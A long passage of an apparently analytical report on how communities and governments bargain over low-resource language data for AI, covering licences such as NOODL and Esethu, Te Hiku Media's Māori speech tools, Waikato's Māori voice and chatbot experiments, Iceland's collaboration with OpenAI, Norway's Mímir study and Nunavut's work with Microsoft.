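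Gated hosting makes this somewhat less likely. The host shows the terms and requires visitors to log in, identify themselves and accept before they can download the data. The isiXhosa dataset is gated this way on Hugging Face, whose tools also let a provider record requests and monitor use. The Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where providers share datasets but keep ownership and control, hosts DhoNam. Tarkowski describes the platform's approach as deliberately adding friction.

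NOODL nearly requires a gate, because the provider can't charge a company in California and give a student in Nairobi free access unless it knows who is asking. A gate also gives the provider evidence that a named user accepted a contract, so it doesn't have to rely on copyright alone. The provider can also hold back the files until it receives the benefit, which is more useful than a right to sue afterwards.

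Requiring users to accept terms before they download a dataset doesn't give much protection afterwards. A user can give a false name or pass the files to someone who never accepted the terms, and the host can't see what happens on a company's own servers. Te Hiku keeps much more control, because its customers send in audio and get text back without ever receiving the archive or the model. If Te Hiku suspects a violation, it can cut off access the same day. The drawback is that somebody has to keep the service running, which adds a cost that a downloadable dataset doesn't have.

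Some Māori organisations also want to control the machines that store their data. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) reports on a network called Te Pā Tūwatawata that lets them store data independently of the government. Such storage protects unpublished material best.

### The case for giving the data away

For many small languages, the most likely result of a conditional licence is that nobody uses the data. Suppose a company is considering the earlier invented language, whose D is $10,000 a year. It has to email a university, wait for a committee to define a benefit and then pay a lawyer to review the answer. Even RNZ and Te Hiku, which were on the same side, needed nine months. The company will spend more than $10,000 before it has trained anything, so it will leave the language out, and the speakers will get neither money nor a product.

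An open licence requires no negotiation, so it serves people the community has never heard of, such as a student in Toronto who wants to build a keyboard for her grandmother's language but would never write to a licensing committee. It also gets the language into research, because scientists who compare a hundred languages use datasets they can download immediately. Developers then improve their models on the languages in those comparisons.

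Open data is also harder to lose. When anyone may keep a copy, the corpus can survive the end of the grant that paid for its server. And it limits how much any one company can charge, because a competitor can use the same recordings to build a cheaper product, which an exclusive deal would prevent.

According to Tarkowski, the bodies that pay for African datasets typically require CC0, so a team that insists on its own terms may not get the money to build its dataset. The requirement is reasonable, because funders are paying for something that everyone can use and can't be expected to administer different conditions for each of 2,000 languages. Iceland also chose to share its data, even though it had state funding.

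This argument is strongest for ordinary material that others could easily record. If a developer can get ten hours of everyday speech by paying ten people, charging for similar recordings will bring in very little, and the community may as well forgo the fee and have the tools.

### Equal terms and unequal computing power

Okorie and Omino argue that open licences are unfair because they give everyone the same permission. They tell a story about four researchers in southern Africa who spend months building a carefully checked corpus in 20 languages. Their funder releases it under CC0, and a large technology company soon turns it into a translation tool that the schools and start-ups whose members contributed can't afford. The researchers have the same legal right to build that tool, but they don't have the computers, staff or customers.

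The story draws on conversations with African developers between 2019 and 2024, and its characters are illustrative. It shows how the harm could happen but not how often it does. Tarkowski adds that the better-equipped company also releases its product first, so people are already using it by the time a local team has found its next grant.

Okorie and Omino support their argument with a 2022 case in which South Africa's Constitutional Court considered blind people's access to books. Copyright law required everyone to get permission before converting a book into an accessible format. The court held that the law couldn't treat people with print and visual disabilities as if their position were the same as other readers'. By analogy, a fair licence would take account of who has computing power. The analogy is only partial, because the court removed a burden from the disadvantaged group, while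 NOODL adds one to the advantaged group. Charging a company in California doesn't by itself give anyone in Kisumu more computing power, though it could if the provider asked for computing time as the benefit.

A simple economic argument also supports charging users different amounts. In a hypothetical example, a dataset is worth $50,000 to one large company and $500 to each of 20 local teams. At a single price of $50,000, only the company buys. At $500, everyone buys and the seller earns $10,500. If the seller can tell the buyers apart, it can charge the company much of the $50,000 and give the local teams free access. Under CC0, everyone gets the data free and the seller earns nothing. The argument fails if the company can get similar data elsewhere.

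The gap in computing power matters less for some products than it did when Okorie and Omino began these conversations. A university can now rent enough computing power to tune Meta's smallest speech recogniser to a single language. Big companies now have a larger advantage in distribution. A local team may build the better Dholuo recogniser and still lose users to the one that comes with the phone. Conditions on training data can usefully delay that. A community could give local developers exclusive use of a new corpus for two years and then open it to everyone, which would keep most of the benefits of open release.

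When a company does pay, someone also has to decide who benefits. NOODL's drafters offer a "split sheet", on which contributors record at the start who did what and what percentage each person holds. Agreeing on those percentages is difficult even in a small group, and a radio archive can include thousands of speakers, many of whom have died. In *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) followed Tattle, an Indian organisation, as it built safety datasets with social workers, journalists and activists. One dataset had only 23 contributors, but Tattle still struggled to settle what fair pay was, what rights people kept over their contributions and whose views should decide what happened to the data.

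### Datasets that nobody can combine

Every new licence makes datasets harder to merge, and low-resource languages need merged datasets more than most because each collection is so small. Van Gassen (2026), in *Open but Incompatible*, checked the licences of more than twenty families of African corpora and worked out which ones a researcher could lawfully combine. Even the standard Creative Commons licences conflict. CC BY-SA requires adapted data to stay available for commercial use, which CC BY-NC prohibits, so no licence for a merged dataset can satisfy both.

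The same reasoning extends to the new licences:

| Datasets | Can a researcher publish them as one merged dataset? |
|---|---|
| CC0 and CC BY | Yes, with credit |
| CC BY and CC BY-SA | Yes, under CC BY-SA |
| CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC | No |
| CC BY-SA and NOODL | No, because CC BY-SA forbids extra conditions such as benefit sharing |
| NOODL and Esethu | Apparently not, because each requires its own terms for the result |

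A researcher who wanted to combine DhoNam's Dholuo data and Lelapa's isiXhosa data in one published corpus would need special permission from at least one provider, even though the people behind both licences want African researchers to build on each other's work.

Some labels are also wrong. Van Gassen found that WAXAL, a collection of African speech, is labelled CC BY, but its Hugging Face page contradicts this. Tanzil, a source of Quran translations, is also labelled CC BY, but its terms include a NoDerivs clause. That clause rules out nearly everything a language researcher would want to do with the text, even splitting it into tokens or adding grammatical notes. A team that trusts the label can spend a year annotating the text and then be unable to publish the result.

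Researchers can avoid some of these problems by publishing a script that downloads each dataset from its own host and merges the datasets on the user's computer. This works only while the hosts stay online. Van Gassen found that 402 of the 405 web addresses behind the Congolese Radio Corpus no longer worked.

Incompatible licences conflict when someone publishes a dataset that merges the two collections. Large developers are less affected because they can train on both in private without having to publish anything. The conflict therefore mainly hinders researchers who share their work, including most of the people building tools for these languages in Africa.

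## Communities that build their own models

A licence matters only when someone else wants the data. A community can also keep its data and build its own tools, which means it loses less if it turns a developer down.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sharing an archive would do a community 6 worth of harm through lost control and risk of misuse, and that the developer would give it a transcription tool worth 5 in return. Sharing would leave the community worse off by 1, so r, the least it would accept, is 1. If the community already has its own tool worth 4, the developer's tool adds only 1, and r rises to 5. If D is 6, the price halfway between r and D rises from 3.5 to 5.5.

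A plan to build a tool gives a community much less bargaining power than a working tool does. If building would cost 3, a community with only a plan would gain only 1 by building its own, and r is 2. Once it has paid to build the tool, only the cost of running it affects the community's choice.

### From tape archive to speech recogniser

In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Mahelona (2022) explains that the station Te Hiku Media had to make its own te reo Māori models because big technology companies did not yet see an economic opportunity in the language.

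According to *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), Te Hiku's own history, the radio station's move to digital began with a meeting with elders in May 2013. About 84% of the members of its five tribes live outside the far north, too far away to hear a local station. Its archive includes about 1,000 hours of native speakers. In 2017, after a project to digitise thousands of hours of audio, staff began transcribing interviews with elders and found the work painfully slow. The next year, Te Hiku won a grant to automate transcription from the Ka Hao Fund, a government fund for Māori digital technology, and worked with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science.

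At first, elders came to the station to read phrases aloud. Te Hiku most wanted to transcribe speech like theirs, but according to NVIDIA, the project also needed children, middle-aged people and second-language learners, and far more recordings. So Te Hiku ran a public campaign in 2018, and about 2,500 people read some 200,000 phrases in ten days. MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) puts the total at 310 hours, or five to six seconds a phrase and about seven minutes a person.

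Te Hiku had told contributors that it would look after their recordings and that they would still own them. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project, said, "No one could've done it except for a Māori organization." That may be too strong, but Meta's later alternative, paying ten speakers in each language, was designed to produce only ten hours of recordings.

The archive needed more work than the campaign recordings because its tapes had no transcripts. The transcribers had no agreed spelling at first, so Te Hiku's language experts wrote guidelines on spelling, numbers, word-for-word transcription and where to divide a recording. The guidance on dividing recordings matters with older speakers, because software can mistake their pauses for the ends of sentences.

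Te Hiku adapted its first recogniser from an existing open-source Mozilla model, according to MIT Technology Review. Duncan and colleagues say only that they used Mozilla's design. They put the training data at nearly 400 hours, so the final set was probably larger than the ten-day total. The team then trained a bilingual model from scratch on its own data, reasoning that a model covering only Māori and New Zealand English could compete with much larger ones if the transcripts were good. The finished model has 120 million parameters, which take up about 240 megabytes at two bytes each, compared with 3.1 gigabytes for Whisper, so a small organisation can run it cheaply.

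The team trained its models on eight NVIDIA A100 graphics processors, which is a lot of equipment for a tribal radio station but very little for an AI company. The training took place in what Mahelona called a "derelict, rundown, musky-smelling building".

Most of the known funding was public. In 2019 the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment funded Te Hiku's Papa Reo, the only project in that funding round not led by a university. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes the project as a seven-year effort to build a platform that smaller Indigenous communities can use to make their own tools. Mahelona's 2022 slides list $15 million in funding, without specifying the currency. That is about $70 per Māori speaker, which a company would not have spent if it hoped to earn only a few dollars a year from some of them.

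Te Hiku therefore depends partly on government money to stay independent of technology companies. If the seven years of Papa Reo funding began soon after the award, they end in 2026 or 2027.

The recogniser now powers Kaituhi, a public transcription service that does the job Te Hiku's community had asked for. Native Hawaiians and Mohawk people in Canada have started similar projects. Technology companies have also taken more interest in Māori. Peter-Lucas Jones told Scoop (2024) that the pronunciation in OpenAI's and Google's tools was so bad that the companies clearly had no proficient speakers working on them. *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, 2026) reported that Google had worked with the Māori Language Commission to improve how its maps pronounce place names. The commission was also a partner in the 2017 campaign that collected place names for an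 app Google couldn't deliver. Because Te Hiku has its own tools, it loses little by refusing Google, but it can't stop another Māori body from agreeing to work with the company.

### A voice for one dialect

Te Hiku also made a synthetic Māori voice. According to the University of Waikato's *A new reo Maori AI Voice*, it speaks a distinctly northern dialect, and the tribes of Waikato or Maniapoto, further south, might want voices of their own. Soutar, a Māori interviewee in Microsoft's *How AI is helping Māori recover their own voices* (2024), does not share some people's concerns about big global models but still finds it "strange to speak about your own history in someone else's voice".

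Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, and his master's student Kingsley Eng built a voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. They recorded one speaker, the translator and teacher Ngaringi Katipa. She read from books for 4.5 hours, then read a list of sentences and rare words compiled by Keegan's brother Peter, a linguist. After cleaning, they had 7 hours and 45 minutes of audio.

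Māori spelling is a good guide to pronunciation, but small differences can change a word's meaning. *Keke* is a cake, *kēkē* is an armpit and *kekē* is to creak. Keegan and Eng first gave the model plain letters, then tried converting the text into phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language). Phonemes worked far better, because the model no longer had to learn from a few hours of audio which letters stand for which sounds. They adapted draft Māori rules from eSpeak NG, a free program, to do the conversion. They compared three open-source designs and chose Piper, which can run without an internet connection.

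A synthetic voice's word error rate (WER) measures how much a transcript of its speech differs from the text it was given. The Waikato voice scored 6.78%, so nearly all its words are recognisable. WER doesn't measure whether the voice sounds like someone from Maniapoto, so a professional Māori language evaluator also rated its pronunciation, naturalness and expressiveness.

Keegan and Eng then asked 68 fluent speakers to tell recordings of Katipa from synthetic ones. They were right 65% of the time. If half the clips were real, guessing would give 50%, and listeners who recognised three clips in ten and guessed the rest would score 65%. The result is more impressive because some of the listeners were Katipa's relatives. Still, synthesising one voice reading sentences aloud is a much narrower task than transcribing whoever calls a radio station.

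Google paid for much of this work. According to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025), the company emailed Keegan to offer money he hadn't applied for. The gift was substantial, though the university can't disclose the amount. Google attached no conditions and took no share in the voice, and the money allowed Keegan to pay Katipa fairly. Keegan is grateful but says, "We can't rely on a large international company to come and save our language." An unrestricted gift is about the best deal a community could hope for, but other communities can't plan on getting one.

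Deciding who should control the voice has taken longer than recording it. In September 2025 the university expected it to be ready in a couple of months. It was still in testing the following February, according to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026). By May it was ready for use, but Keegan had not released it publicly. The voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary law, but Keegan thinks it also belongs to a collective because she inherited the language from her ancestors. He was discussing guardianship with the three tribes she belongs to. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, donated a year of hosting and computing power, after which somebody will have to pay for them.

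### Chatbots on consumer graphics cards

Keegan wants each tribe to eventually have its own language model. The University of Waikato has tested what a small team can do with text, and the results were much worse than for speech. Its report, *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, points out that Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on 16,000 processors costing $25,000 to $30,000 each, or at least $400 million in total. The Waikato team mostly used consumer graphics cards with 11 or 24 gigabytes of memory, because it wanted to keep the models and data on campus. It could run and fine-tune other people's models, but could not train a large one of its own.

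To fit models onto these cards, the team stored each parameter in as little as four bits instead of the usual sixteen or more, and trained small adapters rather than fine-tuning whole models.

Finding data was harder. Fine-tuning a chatbot requires questions paired with good answers, and the team found no high-quality set in Māori. It used Google Translate to translate about 30% of an English set, although a native speaker had judged such translations poor. It also made pairs from theses written in Māori, treating each sentence as a question and the next as its answer.

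The fine-tuned models mostly failed. One version of Llama 2 described the Treaty of Waitangi as an agreement between the governments of India and Asia. When asked what school is good for, it got stuck repeating the word *momo*. Another model, InternLM2, had apparently lost the ability to answer questions and translated them instead, sometimes poorly. A prompt about the Kīngitanga, the Māori King movement, produced "Give me a handful of kumara from the King's storehouse" (*kūmara* are sweet potatoes).

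The team then stopped fine-tuning and used retrieval-augmented generation with unmodified models instead. In this method, software divides a document into passages, finds the ones most similar to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The model can answer from these passages without having been trained on the facts in them. The community can keep its documents on its own computer and correct them at any time.

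Most of these attempts failed too. The team asked what a *korowai* (cloak) is for, using a Māori article about education as the source. The right answer was that it keeps the wearer warm and is a sign of prestige. Llama 3.1's answer was *he tiakareti*, "a chocolate". Only Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, produced answers the team called reasonable, and even that is generous, since its answer about the cloak mentioned neither warmth nor prestige. The report's closing summary lists its accuracy as 82%, but nothing in the experiments supports that figure.

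The search step may be partly at fault. The software that compared questions with passages came from a model whose vocabulary does not seem to cover Māori, so it could easily have picked the wrong passages. An earlier trial with an English document gave reasonable answers. The team recommends training search software on Māori text, which would be a much smaller project than building a new chatbot.

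Narrower tools did better. A small model restored missing macrons reasonably well and converted the older spelling with doubled vowels almost perfectly. Another model distinguished human-written Māori from machine translation with about 98% accuracy, which could help keep machine-written pages out of a corpus. However, the translated text came from a set of chatbot instructions and the human text from elsewhere, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the subject matter.

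The models tested all date from July 2024 or earlier, so their failures are a poor guide to what the same team could do today. By 2026, ChatGPT and Claude answered fluently in the standard Māori used in schools and on national television. Open models tend to trail the best commercial ones by months, so a current open model could probably explain correctly what a cloak is for.

Fluency is not enough for Keegan, because the companies took the text without asking and own the result. The Waikato report's summary also uses the name "ChatGPT reo" for output that is well formed but culturally inauthentic. Such output is a plausible worry, especially for dialects, but the experiments did not measure cultural authenticity.

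### Dependence on someone else's base model

A team can avoid foreign models by training a small one from scratch. Lelapa AI, the company behind the Esethu licence, did this in 2024 with InkubaLM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters for Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiZulu and isiXhosa. It was trained on about 2.4 billion tokens of text, including some English and French. Lelapa reported that InkubaLM performed nearly as well as much larger models on several African-language tests, and better than many of them at judging whether a text is positive or negative. That skill is useful for sorting customer messages, but a general assistant needs to do far more.

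The five African languages have well over 100 million speakers in total, but the training text was still less than 2% of 144 billion tokens, the threshold below which Longpre and colleagues found it better to start from an existing model. A tribe would have far less text. Te Hiku's 1,000 hours of native speakers are very valuable for speech recognition, but they would be a tiny amount of pretraining data for a chatbot. If someone transcribed them all, they would come to roughly 9 million words, less than one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

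Training from scratch doesn't guarantee consent either. Lelapa assembled its text largely from public datasets, and the people who wrote public text have seldom agreed to its use in AI.

A community that wants a general assistant will therefore nearly always need a base model, one that somebody else has pretrained on general data. Other outside help creates less dependence:

| What comes from outside | Does it carry what a developer learned from other people's data? | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
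|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | No | Not once the community has bought them |
| Open-source training code | No | Not the copies people already have |
| A downloaded base model | Yes | Hard to do, but the supplier can stop releasing new ones |
| An assistant on a company's servers | Yes | Yes, at any time |

Downloading a model can itself require permission. To get Llama 3.1, the Waikato team had to send Meta names, dates of birth, affiliations and job titles, and approval could take some time. African researchers use similar access requirements to protect their speech data, but in this case a Māori researcher had to request access to a model that Meta may have trained on Māori text without Māori permission.

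The Waikato team could not check this, because the developers of the main models it tested have not published their training data. Llama 2 understood some Māori before the team fine-tuned it, so its training data must have included Māori text. Te Hiku refused to put its improved version of Whisper into production over the same problem. If Te Hiku applied that rule to chatbots, it would have to reject nearly every capable base model.

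Some developers are more open. Swiss universities released Apertus in 2025 with documentation of its training data, and its developers left out websites that had opted out of AI crawling. This is an improvement, but a site's failure to opt out doesn't mean the community consented, because few volunteers running websites in a small language would have known they could opt out.

A strict rule about consent makes more sense for speech recognition than for general assistants. Te Hiku could refuse Whisper and still have a recogniser that did better on the voices its community cares about. A community that refuses every base model for a general assistant has no comparable substitute, and its members will probably use ChatGPT anyway. Keegan told the NZ Herald that the big companies have billions of dollars and perhaps thousands of engineers. For most communities, the better compromise is probably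 to run a downloaded model on their own machines and let it consult their documents without training it on them. The documents then stay on the community's machines, and the community can switch models when one trained on better-sourced data appears, though this does nothing about how the first model's developer got its data.

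## Governments that bargain for a language

A tribe that wants a general assistant in its language has to build on someone else's model because it could never afford to pretrain its own. A government can afford much more, even if its language has no more speakers than the tribe's. It also writes laws, runs schools and can get a meeting with the head of an AI company.

### What a state has to bargain with

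A state can spend money on a language without earning it back from customers. The *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, proposes spending at least ISK 100 million a year on core projects, 60 million on getting the technology into products and 40 million on maintenance. The total is about €1.4 million a year, or €4 for each of the 350,000 speakers the ministry counts. The company in the earlier invented example could expect only 50 cents a year per speaker.

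Public money can also raise D, the marginal value of the data to a developer. Iceland's previous programme refunded half the eligible cost of developing products that used Icelandic language technology. If a government did the same for the invented language with 200,000 speakers, the developer's costs would fall from $90,000 to $45,000 a year and D would rise from $10,000 to $55,000. The government pays for the whole increase, so it has good reason to ask for something in return.

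Many states also have a legal deposit library, to which publishers must by law give a copy of what they publish. The state therefore already has material that a community would have to find and persuade each publisher to hand over. Norway's National Library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country, as de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues report in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024). Holding a copy doesn't give the library the right to train a commercial model on it, but a parliament, unlike a radio station, can change copyright law or set up a scheme to pay the owners.

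Governments are large customers too. A ministry that buys software for every school can refuse any product that doesn't support the national language.

### Iceland pays to be included

Te Hiku Media objected that OpenAI had used te reo Māori without asking, whereas Iceland's leaders feared that AI companies would leave Icelandic out. Katrín Jakobsdóttir, a former prime minister, has said that her government saw the importance of getting Icelandic texts and books into AI training, according to *Icelandic Is in Danger of Dying Out Because of AI*. Her co-author, the novelist Ragnar Jónasson, thinks Icelanders are "just a generation away from losing this language".

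Iceland's parliament resolved unanimously in 2014 to address Icelandic's position in digital life. The state programme that followed, completed in 2023, produced large text collections, parallel corpora, voice recordings and tools such as a grammar checker. The public donated thousands of hours of speech in a campaign whose patron was the president. The ministry's account, *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), explains that the government published everything under open licences so that any company could build Icelandic into its products free of charge.

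Few companies did so unprompted. In May 2022 Iceland's president and culture minister led a delegation to the United States to show technology companies what was available, and they met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, the Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic* reported that Icelandic was the first language other than English to feature in the model's development.

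The collaboration began with human feedback, for which Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, assembled 40 volunteers. For each prompt, GPT-4 generated four answers, and a volunteer chose the best one and edited it into an ideal answer. OpenAI then trained the model further on the results. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* says that this method produces results with just 100 examples, whereas Miðeind had earlier fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300,000 examples without getting grammatical Icelandic.

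That comparison overstates the method's effect, because GPT-4 was already a much stronger model before the volunteers worked on it. GPT-4 also still made many mistakes after the 100 examples. In a sample answer about babies napping outdoors, it used feminine adjectives with the masculine noun *vindur* (wind). By September 2024, Iceland had made more than 4 billion words of good text available to OpenAI, along with benchmarks for measuring progress. According to the ministry, OpenAI used the text in GPT-4 Turbo and every later model up to that date.

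Miðeind's experiments also drew OpenAI's attention to how its software split Icelandic words. Software built mainly for English breaks words in other languages into more tokens, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use. Part of the calculation grows with the square of the number of tokens, so doubling the tokens quadruples that part. The ministry says these exchanges helped improve support for many languages, especially in GPT-4o, which has a larger and more multilingual vocabulary. Speakers of other small languages may therefore have benefited from Iceland's work without negotiating.

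Neither the ministry nor OpenAI mentions any payment to Iceland or any promise to keep supporting the language. A deal without either is about what the bargaining model predicts when r, the least a party would accept, is negative, though it looks poor next to the deals news publishers have struck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good Icelandic in ChatGPT is worth 8 to Iceland and that sharing the data costs it 2. Iceland would then pay up to 6 to be included, so r is −6. If D is 2, the price halfway between r and D is −2, which means Iceland pays 2 and each side gains 4.

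How much Iceland gained is hard to establish. Miðeind's tests showed gradual improvement with each GPT update, but the models were getting better at nearly everything, and only OpenAI could have trained a version without the Icelandic data for comparison. Iceland also has little to withhold now, because anyone can download the open corpora. Iceland could not use them to press OpenAI if a future model got worse at Icelandic. It can still offer new benchmarks and the time of people who know the language well.

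### Books in shuffled fragments

Iceland's government could freely publish its own documents, but it needed novelists' permission to use their novels. The novelists feared losing sales to copying and feared that models could imitate their style. The state programme reached a compromise with the Writers' Union. Contributed manuscripts would be cut into fragments of about 500 words and added to the corpus in random order, by default without the author's name.

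A model can learn vocabulary and sentence structure from such fragments, but it can't learn how a plot develops over 200 pages or reproduce a whole book. The missing names prevent a user from asking for a story in a particular author's style, but they also rule out attribution, one of the easiest things for a developer to offer. The ministry's description of the compromise mentions no fee.

Payment has since become contentious. In July 2026 the writer Hildur Knútsdóttir said that developers of an AI app for teaching children to read had offered her "cooperation", but that they wanted her text and did not plan to pay for it (Bjarnar, *Vilja fá ókeypis aðgang að gommu af höfundarvörðu efni*, 2026). The previous month, Arnþórsson had called public data a national resource and argued that the state must build its own language model (*Opinber gögn eru þjóðarauðlind*, 2026).

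A government-appointed group has since made 69 proposals on language technology, data, copyright and other subjects, according to Iceland Review's *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools, Language and Government* (2026). In *Gervigreind, til góðs?*, Magnússon (2026) quotes the group's aim of using AI "in Icelandic and on our own terms". Using AI "on our own terms" is a bigger ambition than that of the 2022 delegation, which went to America mainly to get Icelandic included at all.

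### What Norwegian books and newspapers are worth

In late 2023, organisations of rights holders asked the Norwegian government for compensation if developers trained on their material. The Ministry of Culture and Equality wanted evidence before designing a compensation scheme, so it told the National Library to measure how much the material helps in training. The library worked with two universities on the study, called the Mímir project.

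To measure D at full scale, the Mímir team trained two models from scratch, each with 7 billion parameters and about 256 billion tokens of training. The base model was trained on 40 billion words, largely from web pages, government reports, Wikipedia and books out of copyright. The extended model was trained on 82 billion words, which included the base set and the books and newspapers that publishers control. Since both models processed the same number of tokens, the base model went through its text about three times and the extended model about twice.

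The team then gave both models 28 tasks in Norwegian, ranging from translation and summaries to the correct use of commas. The extended model scored 6.73% higher on average.

This measures marginal value, though in test scores rather than kroner, and some of the gain could have come from added foreign-language text rather than the publishers' books and newspapers. The extended set has 42 billion more words than the base set, but the publishers' material accounts for only 26 billion of them. Most of the rest must be foreign-language text, because the team kept the proportions of the languages fixed and so added more Swedish, Danish, Icelandic and English as the Norwegian part grew.

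To compare types of text, the team took the finished base model and trained it for another 10,000 steps on one selection at a time. These are some of the results:

| Text added to the base model | Billions of words | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.51% |
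| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.40% |

Extra training alone may explain part of the gains, since the paper describes no model trained for the additional 10,000 steps on ordinary base text. It can't explain all of them, because the model trained for those steps on fiction got worse.

Newspapers alone did almost as well as the best selection in the table, with less than half as many words. Fiction lowered the average score but made the model's writing more varied. A scheme that paid strictly by these scores would give novelists nothing, and they could fairly object that no task tested whether a model could write a story or follow a plot. De la Rosa and colleagues call for tests that would assess fiction's value more fairly.

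The table is also relevant to who should negotiate with whom. Newspapers and nonfiction add 6.37% and 3.22% on their own but only 6.52% together, so a developer that already has the newspapers gains almost nothing from the nonfiction. Suppose each percentage point is worth 1 to a developer and neither group of publishers would lose anything by selling. If they sell together, they get half of 6.52, or 3.26. If they sell separately, the newspapers can bargain over the 3.30 they add to the nonfiction, and the book publishers over the 0.15 they add to the newspapers. Half of each totals about 1.7. Selling together therefore nearly doubles their income, as Horn and Wolinsky's result for substitutes would predict. Dividing the joint income by Shapley value would give the newspapers about three quarters of it.

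Each score comes from a single training run, so a gap of 0.15 points could easily be noise. The broader conclusion that the two types of text overlap is safer.

### The same books added to an existing model

Few developers train a model from scratch, so the team repeated the main comparison starting from Mistral 7B, a French company's model trained mostly on English. This time the books and newspapers made very little difference. The version trained without them ranked higher on some skills, including general knowledge.

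De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. A model that has already processed a great deal of text may improve little with more, whatever its quality. Or Mistral's training data may already have included similar Norwegian material, which would explain why D is low. The team can't tell which is right because Mistral hasn't published its training data, and they regret not having used a fully documented model. If the first explanation is right, publishers have little to sell to a company with a strong model, but if the second is right, they may have a claim for what the company already took.

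Further training on nearly 5,000 instructions that research assistants prepared also narrowed the gap between the base and extended models. A few people writing good examples can therefore replace some of what a library of copyrighted books contributes. These findings suggest that publishers have more to sell to a public body that wants an independent Norwegian model than to a foreign company that already has a capable one.

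The team had planned to release the base models, whose training data included some newspapers covered by an older agreement for language technology. After the study showed publishers that their text was useful, some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of that agreement. The team removed the affected newspapers, about 1 billion words, and trained replacements that performed as well as the originals, which showed the state that it could do without those newspapers.

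No small community could have run this experiment. It took 17 models and 270,000 hours of processor time, some of which Google donated. Te Hiku trained its models on eight processors, which would have needed about four years to do the same work, even if they were as fast as the ones Norway used. Other communities can still use the findings, but with some caution, since Norwegian has far more text than most of their languages.

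### Partial powers and shared models

Wales has a government and a large public sector, but the UK Parliament controls its copyright law. In 2024 the Welsh Government agreed to work with OpenAI on improving ChatGPT's Welsh, as McKay reports in *Welsh Government Partners with OpenAI to improve Welsh language ChatGPT*. The minister responsible presented the partnership as a step towards a million speakers by 2050, up from about 875,000. Wales has more than twice as many speakers as Iceland but appears to have less text. The 4 billion words that Iceland offered OpenAI are more than four times the amount of Welsh text in the training mixture that *MrBERT* describes.

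The Faroe Islands are at an earlier stage. All Things Nordic's *Faroe Islands Put Their Language at the Heart of a New National AI Strategy* (2026) describes 14 measures, proposed in November for 2027 to 2030, that still need funding. Iceland's openly released text helps any developer handle Faroese without asking anyone in Tórshavn, which lowers D, but it also makes a Faroese tool cheaper to build locally.

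Small states can also pool their efforts. Nina Teigland of Norway's Language Council points out that the Nordic countries are a fairly small market for the technology giants, whose interests don't always match the region's. *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller* (Teigland, 2026) therefore calls for the region to develop its own models, and the new Nordic-Baltic AI centre could help. An earlier joint effort, TrustLLM, set out to build a model for the Germanic languages with €7 million over three years. About a fifth of the money went to Miðeind and the University of Iceland. That share is modest for a large model but about equal to one year's spending under Iceland's own plan.

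Switzerland went further and trained a base model, Apertus, for anyone to use. The plan, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), was to publish the source code, the parameters and the training data, with text from more than 1,000 languages. This may be more useful to communities elsewhere than a deal with OpenAI, because they can inspect the training data before they build on the model. But including a language in the training data doesn't ensure that the model will write it well.

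### Nunavut and Microsoft

Icelandic and Norwegian are the main languages of the states that negotiate for them. A government has less reason to make an effort for a minority's language, so the most favourable case is one where the minority runs the government. An example is Nunavut, a territory in northern Canada where about 80% of the population is Inuit. Its government has worked with Microsoft on tools for Inuktut, the collective name for the Inuit languages.

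Microsoft had tried before, through its Local Language Program, which began in 2004. In Nunavut, the program relied on experts at the Pirurvik Centre, an Inuit language and culture organisation. By spring 2009 they had produced Inuktitut versions of Windows and Office and coined computing terms such as *ikiaqqijjut* for the internet. Spano and Zhang report that the software was never widely used. Gavin Nesbitt, Pirurvik's co-founder, said he would not recommend such a project to "a language that doesn't have spare capacity", because it can occupy the best experts for years.

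r should also include the time that speakers give to the company's work, which is easy to overlook. If a language has five people who can settle questions of terminology, and a company takes up half their time for two years, the community loses five person-years that could have gone into teaching or recording stories, and a free product may not make up for that.

The newer partnership has gone better. Microsoft added Inuktitut to its translator in January 2021, then Inuinnaqtun, an endangered Inuit language, with the help of the Kitikmeot Heritage Society. It added synthetic speech in December 2024. This time the government committed to using the tools in public services, which gives people a reason to use them and Microsoft a reason to maintain them.

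Microsoft gets a better product, good publicity and closer ties with a customer. It also gets a continuing supply of data, since the government says the translator improves as Inuktitut speakers use it and provide input. Spano and Zhang found it unclear how far Inuit own the data behind the tools or can decide how Microsoft uses it. Even an Inuit-majority government has not clearly secured control over the data, which is a discouraging precedent for minorities with less political power.

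Nunavut's dependence on Microsoft may be part of the reason. After a ransomware attack in 2019, the government called on the company to help rebuild its computer systems. A government has some influence as a large customer, but if its offices run on Microsoft's software, it can't easily threaten to leave over the ownership of a translation corpus.

### Minorities with no government of their own

The Sámi have elected parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland, but those bodies don't write copyright law or run the national libraries. Mímir tested models in both written forms of Norwegian but not in any Sámi language. Legal deposit still covers books published in Sámi, so the state can hold a Sámi author's work regardless of what Sámi institutions want.

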